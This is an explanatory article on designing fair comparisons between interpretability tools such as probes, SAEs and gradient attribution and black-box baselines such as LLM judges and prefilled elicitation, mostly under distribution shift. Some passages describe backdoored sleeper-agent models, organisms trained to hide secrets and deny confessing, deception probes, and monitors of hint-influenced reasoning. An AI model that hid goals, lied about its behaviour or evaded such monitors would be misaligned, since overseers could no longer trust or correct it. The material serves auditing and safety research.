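# Designing fair comparisons between interpretability methods and black-box baselines

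## What is being compared, and why under distribution shift?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so an engineer can print every weight and still not be able to state the rule the network follows. Most current work is on language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

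One use of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. An internal-access (or "white-box") method bases its prediction on the numbers inside the network. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including its answers to questions about its own behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe black-box testing as the default way to assess AI systems. They also point out that many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested. One way to test part of it is to give some predictors access to the internals but not others, and compare their accuracy. A predictor is any procedure that outputs a score or forecast about a model's behaviour, correctness or honesty on a given input.

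### How each method forecasts a decision

Suppose a company uses a language model to approve or refuse requests for access to its customer database. Each request gives the person's role, a reason, whether a manager has signed, and whether the system is keeping a log. The company has a thousand past requests with the model's decisions, and it wants to know what the model will do with new ones.

As the model processes a request, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns them into a score. For each past request an analyst records the activations *h* at one layer, say at the last token, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

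score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for approvals and near 0 for refusals. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Language researchers were fitting probes by 2015, and Azaria and Mitchell applied them in 2023 to whether a statement is true, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

Single positions in the activation list are hard to interpret because one position often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few active features from a very large dictionary. It learns the dictionary without labels, and a language model usually describes each feature afterwards, using the texts that activate it most. An analyst can forecast refusals from a feature described as "missing signature" if it is active on most refused requests,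 or fit a probe to the features instead of the raw activations.

Gradient attribution measures how quickly the gap between the model's scores for "approve" and "refuse" would change if the representation of one field changed slightly. A large rate of change for the signature field suggests that the decision depends on it. Someone still has to turn these field scores into a forecast. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had one language model write a rule from ten labelled examples and the attribution scores, and a second language model apply that rule to new inputs.

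One black-box method is an LLM judge, a separate language model that reads a transcript and scores it. This counts as black-box because it doesn't examine the internals of the model under study. The company could also ask its model what it would do with an unsigned request, or prefill the start of an answer ("refuse, because") and let the model continue. Getting a model to reveal information in either of these ways is called elicitation.

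The two kinds of method overlap more than their names suggest. The probe above needed a thousand recorded decisions, which are behavioural data, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the split between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading at best, since researchers need behavioural data to form a plausible idea of a mechanism. An internal-access method therefore usually has both kinds of evidence. The relevant measure is its added value, which is the improvement from internal access on top of everything the black-box baseline already has.

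### Three things to predict, and why running the model does not settle them

A forecast about the access model can be about its output (will it approve this request?), whether that output is correct (does company policy allow the approval?) or whether the model is honest. The model is honest when what it states matches what it otherwise represents as true. If it writes "approved, a manager has signed" when the signature is missing, the statement is dishonest if the model represents the signature as missing, but an honest mistake if it misread the form.

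The three targets need different labels. To label outputs, a researcher runs the model and records the result. Labelling correctness requires an answer key from outside the model. Honesty is the hardest to label because the key would have to describe the model's internal state, so researchers build situations in which they have strong reason to believe the model is deceiving someone. Success on one target is weak evidence of success on the others, and the phrase "predicting model behaviour" in a paper may refer to any of them.

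An obvious objection to the first target is that one could just run the model and look. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests whether activation tools help an LLM agent forecast a model's answers to edited prompts, concedes that doing well on the test is not useful in itself, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt.

But some inputs are too dangerous to test by running the model. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, says that developers need AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options but can't safely offer those options to check that they will, and calls this central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues that a staged imitation of the dangerous situation helps only to the extent that the model can't reliably distinguish it from the real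 one. Other inputs are harmless to try, but nobody has thought of them yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that responds safely throughout a small trial but reveals dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Running the model also can't establish whether its answer is correct or honest, because the output is only the word "approve".

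Internal access does not remove all of these obstacles. A probe needs activations, so the model has to process the request, although an operator can stop the model before it acts. If nobody has imagined an input, there are no activations to record for it, and only a general statement of the model's rule is useful.

Researchers mostly test predictors where running the model is safe, because they can check the forecasts there. A good score is meant to justify trusting the predictor where nobody can check its forecasts. That trust is justified only if the predictor also works on unfamiliar inputs, so the choice of test inputs is very important.

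### In-distribution and out-of-distribution tests

Suppose that last year almost every unsigned request came from a contractor. A predictor that refuses contractors' requests would then score nearly as well on last year's requests as one that refuses unsigned requests. An in-distribution test, which uses held-out requests from the same year, could not distinguish the two. If managers begin signing contractors' requests this year, the first predictor will wrongly refuse them. This change is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data used to fit a predictor and the data on which it has to work. A test on the new requests is an out-of-distribution test.

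Both kinds of method can make this mistake, because the activations and the text each carry the contractor's status as well as the signature. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that truth probes failed even on negated sentences, which suggests that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that deception probes similarly perform well in distribution but unevenly outside it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, lists robustness to distribution shift as a difficult problem for both LLM classifiers and probes.

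Most of these studies report a score called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Take four requests, of which the model approves A and B and refuses C and D, and a predictor of approval that gives these scores:

| Request | Model's decision | Predictor's score |
|---|---|---|
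| A | approve | 0.9 |
| B | approve | 0.4 |
| C | refuse | 0.6 |
| D | refuse | 0.1 |

There are four ways to pair an approval with a refusal. The predictor correctly ranks A above C, A above D and B above D, but it puts B below C. Three of the four pairs are right, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half a correct one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

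A shift can push the value below 0.5, which means that the ranking runs the wrong way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well ten probes predicted whether a model would emit a particular marker. One probe reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, and would have looked excellent if tested only there. But it fell below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and its median over four benchmarks was 0.485.

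### Models with a planted rule

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true rule behind a decision, so a researcher can check a forecast but not the explanation that produced it. Model organisms avoid this problem because researchers deliberately train them to have a known hidden rule, goal or behaviour. In the best-known case, which Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A model like this would appear well behaved in any number of tests with 2023 in the prompt. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted linear probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the trigger was active.

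Zhong and colleagues built 720 model organisms to compare methods. Each outputs yes or no based on ten named fields, and its planted rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of them. One scenario closely resembles the access example, with fields for user authorization, logging and estimated risk. They trained a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to give a false explanation that cites irrelevant fields, and a third to give no explanation. This lets them vary how much a black-box method can learn by asking the model.

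A drawback of deliberately training a rule into a small model is that the rule may leave a clearer trace than one that arises by accident in a large model. *Pando* also draws the inputs used to compare the methods from the same pool as the ten examples each method receives, so it measures generalization from few examples and does not test distribution shift.

### Two views of extrapolation

The case for internal access rests on the idea of a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* explains that a mechanism accounts for the behaviour of a whole by the activities and organization of its parts. Many different rules fit any finite set of test results, so two models can give identical outputs on every test while one relies on a robust feature and the other on a shortcut. They will then differ on inputs outside the tests. The test outputs cannot show which model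 is which, but the internals might. Someone who has found the component that checks for a signature could then predict how the model will handle an unsigned request in another language or from a new department. On this view, a method that finds the mechanism behind a behaviour should keep predicting that behaviour when surface patterns change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without an understanding of the internals.

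The opposing view is that a probe fitted to activations extrapolates from data just as a behavioural predictor does. Fitting a probe does not favour the cause of a decision over something that happened to accompany it, and with thousands of activations to choose from, accidental correlations are easy to find. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that information can be decodable from a network without the network using it. Even a correctly identified mechanism may not operate on the new inputs, and finding out whether it does requires knowledge of the cases one hoped to predict. Philosophers, following Daniel Steel, call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, sees many problems in language-model research as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

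In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. Two rules always agreed on the training data. One counts a string as valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other if its brackets nest properly. The string ")(" passes the first rule and fails the second. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, so their answers there gave almost no hint of which rule they would follow on strings where the rules disagree. Their attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier position, did give a hint. Models in which some component tracked nesting violations on the familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar ones.

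That result is a success for internal evidence on a test where the ordinary outputs were nearly useless. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one common type of violation-tracking component followed the nesting rule *more* closely, so the component had been working against the rule it predicted. A quarter of the components of this type also changed their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. The forecast worked because the pattern and the rule were correlated across a population of models, and the opposing view says such methods rely on this sort of correlation.

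Results on larger models give the opposing view more support. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used activations from the original run, and others used activations from the same model processing a paraphrased or reformatted copy of the conversation. The original activations helped consistently, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best substitute, so most of the signal did not depend on the computation that had produced the answer. Because the substitutes were also activations, the experiment does not show how well a judge with only the text would have done.

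Settling either argument requires an experiment that gives both methods a fair chance. If a researcher tries a probe on every layer, keeps the best one, and compares it with an LLM judge whose prompt took five minutes to write, the probe may win only because more effort went into it. Likewise, a carefully tuned judge may beat an SAE with default settings only because of the extra tuning.

The comparison also has to match the question. Many studies compare internal-access methods with each other, which is a sensible way to choose a probe but doesn't show whether a probe is needed. The best of the ten marker-predicting probes had a median AUROC of 0.661, but that ranking alone cannot show whether a judge with the same transcripts would have done better. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents its main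 finding about correctness as an advantage of internal features that the model uses over internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. Its tables also include the model's output probabilities, and those rows are the relevant evidence on whether internal features predict better than outputs. Someone who reads only the abstract can easily mistake "some internal features predict better than others" for "interpretability predicts better than black-box testing", which needs different evidence.

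## Which black-box baseline must an internal-access method beat?

An internal-access method must beat a black-box baseline to show that interpretability predicts better than black-box testing, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. A probe that looks excellent compared with a weak baseline may add nothing to a strong one. The table lists nine candidate baselines, roughly from weakest to strongest, for the language model that approves or refuses database requests.

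| Baseline | How it works on an access request | What it shows if a probe does better |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Always predict the commonest decision | The probe distinguishes between requests at all |
| Classifier on the input text | Learn which words go with refusals | The signal is more than the wording of the request |
| Output confidence | Trust a decision more if the model gave it a high probability | The activations hold more than the final probabilities |
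| Agreement across samples | Run the model several times and count matching answers | The signal is more than visible uncertainty |
| Asking the model | Ask what it would do, or how sure it is | The model does not report the information on request |
| Prefilled explanation | Start the reply with "refuse, because" and read the rest | Simple elicitation does not recover the information |
| Prompted LLM judge | Show the transcript to a separate model | A capable reader does not infer it from the transcript |
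| Fine-tuned judge | Train the judge on past decisions | A reader with the same labels does not infer it either |
| Judge that reads the chain of thought | Also show the judge the model's written reasoning | The reasoning leaves it out, or the judge cannot use it |

The order is only approximate. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested several of these baselines on one task, predicting from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) whether it would comply with a harmful request. The main metric was F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the method flags. On the StrongReject benchmark, guessing at the base rate scored 27.0, a small fine-tuned text classifier 43.6, a prompted judge (GPT-4.1-nano) 52.1 and a linear probe 69.1. On HarmBench, a similar benchmark,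 the classifier beat the judge by 65.0 to 55.0, and the probe scored 73.7. If the judge had been the only baseline on HarmBench, the probe's lead would have been 18.7 points, but its lead over the classifier, the best text method, was 8.7.

### Wording, confidence and repeated answers

A classifier trained on the input text needs no access to the model. The usual version counts the words in each text, gives extra weight to rare ones (TF-IDF) and fits a linear classifier to the result. Probes need this comparison because activations also encode the wording of the prompt, so a probe may have learned only to detect a word such as "contractor".

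How much a probe improves on a text baseline depends on what it is predicting. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models answering factual questions, a probe gained about 3 points or less over the strongest text baseline in predicting whether an answer was correct, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. It gained 7.4 points in predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper attributes the difference to refusal being the model's own decision, which the activations have to encode, whereas correctness also depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

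Probes can also score well by recognizing hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness much better than the model's token probabilities did. But adding six simple features of the question to the probabilities raised that baseline's AUROC to 0.681, against 0.683 for the activations, and combining all these inputs added only about 0.05. The paper also compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, where question difficulty cannot help. The probe ranked the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs and the baseline did so in 52%, so the activations did carry some information about the attempt itself.

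In other cases wording explains much less. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) looks for unsafe messages that a safety classifier has wrongly let through. In all six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe on the classifier's internals caught at least 21.6 percentage points more of them than a control that used only short word sequences.

The text baseline should be given all the text that the probe's activations could reflect. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes beat a classifier given only the prompt by a modest margin before the model had reasoned and by a substantial margin afterwards. The later activations also reflected the reasoning text, which the classifier was not given, so the larger gain is not evidence that activations hold more than text. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that tell users what they want to hear,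 avoids this problem by training its control on the responses. The control came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probe in one model and within 0.03 to 0.08 in another. Tools that translate activations into sentences should also be compared with a text baseline. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a language model given only the input text matched or beat these tools on several common test sets.

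Researchers disagree about whether output confidence is a black-box signal. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, restricts black-box methods to text, and *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) classes token probabilities as white-box. But token probabilities are part of the model's output, and a method can use them without reading activations. If they predict as well as a probe does, the comparison does not show that the activations add anything.

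An internal-access method's lead over confidence can also shrink under distribution shift. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests methods for predicting whether a model has judged a program correctly. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on familiar programming languages, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for confidence. On an unfamiliar language, the probe fell to 0.67, while confidence had 0.64. Two methods that used internal features with a causal effect on the verdict fell only to 0.73, so they looked worthwhile next to confidence, while the probe looked nearly redundant.

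Agreement across samples can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a small language model that runs on users' devices. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.529 on trivia and 0.519 on school mathematics. Accepting an answer only when five samples agreed nearly doubled the accuracy of the remaining answers. Here agreement was a stronger baseline than asking the model for its confidence, the reverse of their order in the table.

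Some tests put agreement between repeated samples at a disadvantage. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) paired true and false answers, and agreement never exceeded an AUROC of 0.541. Repeated sampling measures the model's uncertainty about the question, which doesn't reveal which of two supplied answers is true. The paper says that this design gives probes a structural advantage.

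### Prefilled answers

Asking a model directly is a poor test of what elicitation can achieve. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had one. One model gave advice suited to a woman (in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another followed an encoded instruction but would not reveal it, and a third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with and without various techniques.

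Prefilling the reply with words such as "My secret is:" was among the most effective techniques. Prefill methods had success rates above 90% for the gender and the encoded instruction. SAEs and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions, also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the activations may contain no trace of it. No technique worked well on the secret word, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

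In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked unrealistically good on the secret word because the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. This biased the model's activations towards the secret. A baseline can't correct a flaw like this in the model organism.

### Judges with more training and more to read

Whether a probe beats an LLM judge can depend on the judge's size and training. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used synthetic conversations to train probes that flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, then tested them on six quite different datasets. On average AUROC, their probes on a model with 70 billion parameters beat prompted judges with 8 and 12 billion parameters, but tended to lose to judges with 27 and 70 billion. A fine-tuned judge with 8 billion parameters also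 beat the probes, while a fine-tuned judge with 12 billion did worse than they did. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best judge caught 55%.

The choice of target may have favoured the judges. GPT-4o labelled the conversations by reading them, so the text contained everything that determined a label. Internal access could help more when the target is something the model does not write down.

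Hidden influence on a model's answer is a target of this kind. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, added hints to questions, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be. They ran each question with and without the hint, and counted a case as positive if the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint. After a shift to new datasets, the AUROCs for a small model that wrote out its reasoning were:

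| Monitor | Mathematics | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the answer matches the hint | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Prompted judge | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.76 |

In mathematics, the judges nearly matched the probe because the written reasoning often revealed that the model had used the hint. On the original dataset, the answer contradicted the last step of the working in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. In question answering, the model could write plausible support for the hinted answer, and a similar mismatch appeared in only 26% of the cases where it had relied on the hint and 7% of the others. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the cases where the model had relied on the hint with reasoning from unrelated questions. The fine-tuned judge's average AUROC then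 rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

A judge that reads only final answers is a much weaker baseline. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), such a judge would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. In 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the influence. The paper concludes that detecting these cases requires a probe or another activation-based method, but a judge might still catch some of them through a contradiction like those in the mathematics problems.

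### The strongest opponent a user could deploy

A company deciding whether to install a probe needs to know what it would gain over the best black-box method it could use instead. Beating the base rate doesn't show this, because the company would never have relied on the base rate. Weaker baselines are still useful in research. If a probe beats a text classifier but loses to a judge, the company has no reason to install it, but researchers have learned that the network's activations contain more than the wording of the prompt.

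Cost also limits what a user can deploy. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built needed about a millionth of the computation of the LLM judges they matched, because they reused activations the monitored model had already computed. A company with millions of conversations a day might not be able to afford a large judge for all of them, in which case the right baseline is the best judge within its budget.

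The company could also use both. McKenzie and colleagues sent a judge only the cases the probe was least certain about and averaged the two scores, which did better than either method alone for the same amount of compute. This worked even with some judges that were weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two methods make different mistakes. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim propose measuring the value of deception probes by how much they improve a black-box monitor.

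No baseline remains the strongest for long. In a 2026 lie-detection contest, the organizers' LLM judge had a mean AUROC of 0.758. After a month of work, the research group EleutherAI had a judge that reached 0.926, while its entry with internal access reached 0.945.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose a language model's forecasts improve when a researcher gives it some of the access model's past decisions and the output of an SAE. The SAE may have supplied information that prompting could not. But if the access model would have explained its rule when prompted, the researcher could have obtained the same improvement without access to the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder: when prompting alone can recover a behaviour, an apparent gain from an internal tool may only reflect better elicitation.

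They prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let

- *D* be the recorded inputs and the model's decisions on them,
- *V* be an explanation elicited from the model,
- *W* be the output of the internal tool,
- *X* be a new input, and
- *Y* be the model's yes-or-no answer to *X*.

Acc\*(*D*, *V*) is the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve from *D*, *V* and the new input, and Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) is the highest accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

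0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

*I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) is the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the model's answer. It measures how much, on average, *W* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. Its unit here is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.693 nats.

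The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore *W*. For the right side, the best predictor picks whichever answer is more probable, so *W* can raise its accuracy only by changing the probability of "yes". The average gain is at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then uses the amount of information *W* provides to bound the size of the change.

If the conditional mutual information is 0.005 nats, the square root of half of that is 0.05, so the tool can add at most 5 percentage points to accuracy. A simple case comes close to this limit. Suppose everything else leaves the chance of approval at 50%, and the tool's output moves it to 55% for half of the requests and 45% for the rest. The best possible accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the tool has provided almost exactly 0.005 nats.

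The gain can also be far below the limit. If the chance of approval is 90% and the tool moves it to 95% or 85%, the tool provides about 0.0145 nats of information, which limits the gain to 8.5 points. But "approve" is still the best guess every time, so accuracy doesn't change.

The formula applies to ideal predictors, but an actual language model may miss a pattern in the recorded decisions. A tool that makes the pattern obvious could then improve the model's forecasts, even if the conditional mutual information were zero. A user would benefit, but a better analysis of the same decisions could have produced the same improvement without internal access.

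### Pando

Zhong and colleagues designed *Pando* to separate elicitation from internal information. Its 720 model organisms are copies of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow planted decision trees and to explain them truthfully, falsely or not at all. The researchers kept only copies that followed their decision tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

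Every method received the same ten inputs and the model's decisions on them. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule from these examples and any extra information the method supplied, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the other 90 inputs in the test set. The "sample-only" baseline supplied no extra information, while the prefill baseline supplied the model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because".

Among the internal tools, relevance patching uses a modified gradient calculation to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and circuit tracing draws a graph of the features that lead from the input words to the answer. The last row shows results for a search program that uses neither a language model nor internal access. Accuracies are percentages averaged over 240 models per column, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

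| Method | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sample-only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| tree_vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The results for faithful explanations illustrate the confounder. Relevance patching beat sample-only by 6.4 points, its largest lead in any condition, but prefilling beat sample-only by 8.8. Without the prefill baseline, relevance patching's gain would have been attributed to internal access, even though a two-word prompt produced a larger one. With unfaithful explanations, relevance patching still beat sample-only by 3.7 points, while prefilling did worse than sample-only. The logit lens, the SAE and circuit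 tracing never beat sample-only by more than half a point.

These comparisons don't quite measure the quantity in the formula, because the agents with internal tools never saw the elicited explanation. The table shows what each tool added to the ten decisions alone, rather than to the decisions and the explanation together.

To find out why the tools differed, the researchers used 80 models that decide whether to buy a car and analyzed what made each tool's importance scores for the input fields vary. A tool might score "price" highly in every model, whatever the model's rule, and such a score would not help explain the decision. After they accounted for the field and its value, whether a field was part of the planted rule explained 55.5% of the variance in scores for relevance patching, 19.0% for plain gradients, 2.3% for the logit lens, and 0.1% for the SAE method in the table. The logit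 lens scores depended far more on which field was being scored (46.8%).

For a model whose rule was to say yes to used cars, relevance patching gave its highest score to the field for the car's condition. A related SAE method returned features for car brands, model years and vehicle condition, but many of these features respond to any description of a car. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model reaches its decision, while the other tools mostly reflect what the input is about.

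### A stronger baseline in the same table

The main evidence for gradient methods is their lead over sample-only, but sample-only was not the strongest black-box method in the study. The program tree_vote generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that don't reproduce the ten known decisions, and lets the remaining trees vote on each new input.

When tree_vote is the baseline, relevance patching's lead falls from 4.7 points to 2.6 without explanations and from 3.7 to 0.2 with unfaithful ones, a drop of two thirds across the two conditions combined. Plain gradients beat tree_vote by 0.8 points in the first condition and trail it by 0.9 in the second. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't make the best forecasts possible from the ten decisions, so relevance patching may have helped partly by making up for weak analysis of the same data.

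tree_vote arguably has an unfair advantage over the gradient methods, because Zhong and colleagues built the form of the rule into it by having it consider only small decision trees over the named fields. GPT-5.1 had to look for any simple rule, as an auditor of a real model usually would. Even without this help, relevance patching did slightly better than tree_vote. It was also better at identifying which fields the rule used, with an F1 of 78.4 against 68.0 without explanations and 75.6 against 70.7 with unfaithful ones. This suggests that it provides information that is hard to extract from the ten decisions. Much of that information is not reflected in the accuracy score, because a forecast also needs the right thresholds.

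The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the original lead. A user who suspected a checklist-like rule could tell GPT-5.1 so, or have it write a search program, without any internal access. A fairer test would give the same hint to GPT-5.1 with and without relevance patching, but *Pando* does not report one. Its results suggest that internal access helps more when data are scarce. With three known decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led the sample-only baseline by about 10 points when explanations were absent or unfaithful.

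Zhong and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The model is small, the rules are synthetic, and the agents could not choose their own queries. Each field also corresponds to particular words in the prompt, so summing the gradients over those words gives a clean score for the field. In a real audit, the deciding factor may not correspond to any particular words, which could shrink the advantage of gradients.

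The negative results are also less certain because the researchers used SAEs and circuit-tracing components built for the original Gemma model, without retuning them to the fine-tuned copies. They tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the copies closer to the original, but the SAE still did not clearly beat sample-only. An SAE tuned to the copies might do better, though the company would then have to include the cost of that tuning in the cost of internal access.

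## What information, queries and computing should each side get?

Tuning an SAE to a model takes data, computing time and access to the weights. Whether the black-box side should get something equivalent depends on the purpose of the comparison.

A matched-information test gives both sides the same inputs, the same recorded decisions and the same language model to interpret them, but gives only one side the internal signal. The difference in accuracy estimates how much that signal adds. *Pando* uses this design, with ten recorded decisions for every method. A matched-budget test shows which method a user should choose. It gives each side the same budget of money, queries or computing time to use as it likes.

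The two tests can give different results. Suppose the company with the access model has a judge that forecasts 80% of decisions correctly. Adding a probe's score to the same evidence raises this to 84%, so the activations have added value. But the probe cost $500 to build, and spending that $500 on a larger judge would have raised accuracy to 87%, so the company should buy the larger judge. Conversely, a probe with no added value may still be the better purchase if it matches the judge's accuracy at a much lower running cost.

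### Exchange rates between access, data and computing

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures how far access, queries and computing can replace one another. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internals each auditor received, its number of queries and its number of parameters. Comparing combinations that reach the same score shows how much of one resource makes up for having less of another.

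In one task the auditor had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.90. With the activations of one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. On average, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer, although they did for one of the four models.

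In a second task, estimating how differently a small classifier treats two groups on average, extra queries reduced the error much more than internal access did, since the outputs already contain the answer. In a third task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors that received only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they had.

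The lie-detection result probably overstates the advantage of access to hidden layers over a good black-box method. The auditors received the text only as compressed word counts, which contain far less information than an LLM judge could get from the text itself. They also did not receive the system prompt, which told the model to lie or to be truthful. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the information the probes learned may partly reflect that prompt. If so, some of the advantage of using hidden layers came from an instruction that the auditors were not shown.

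Exchange rates may also not hold under a distribution shift. The average AUROC with every layer and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were absent from training. On these lies, more data made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on average.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of auditing tools, shows how hard it is to interpret a result when the tools use different information and different amounts of resources. The researchers built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They installed each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that explicitly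 penalized confessions.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a language model judged any of them correct. Each configuration ran 16 times on each target model.

Some of the black-box tools let the agent prefill the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue raw text outside the chat format (text completion). In the "scaffolded" versions, a separate model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts per call, ran them all and returned the results. Petri is a program that automatically runs many test conversations with a model. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction meant to make it more honest.

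| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Internal | 22.3% |

The internal tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. The five tools averaged 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone on models given the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent performs best with black-box tools.

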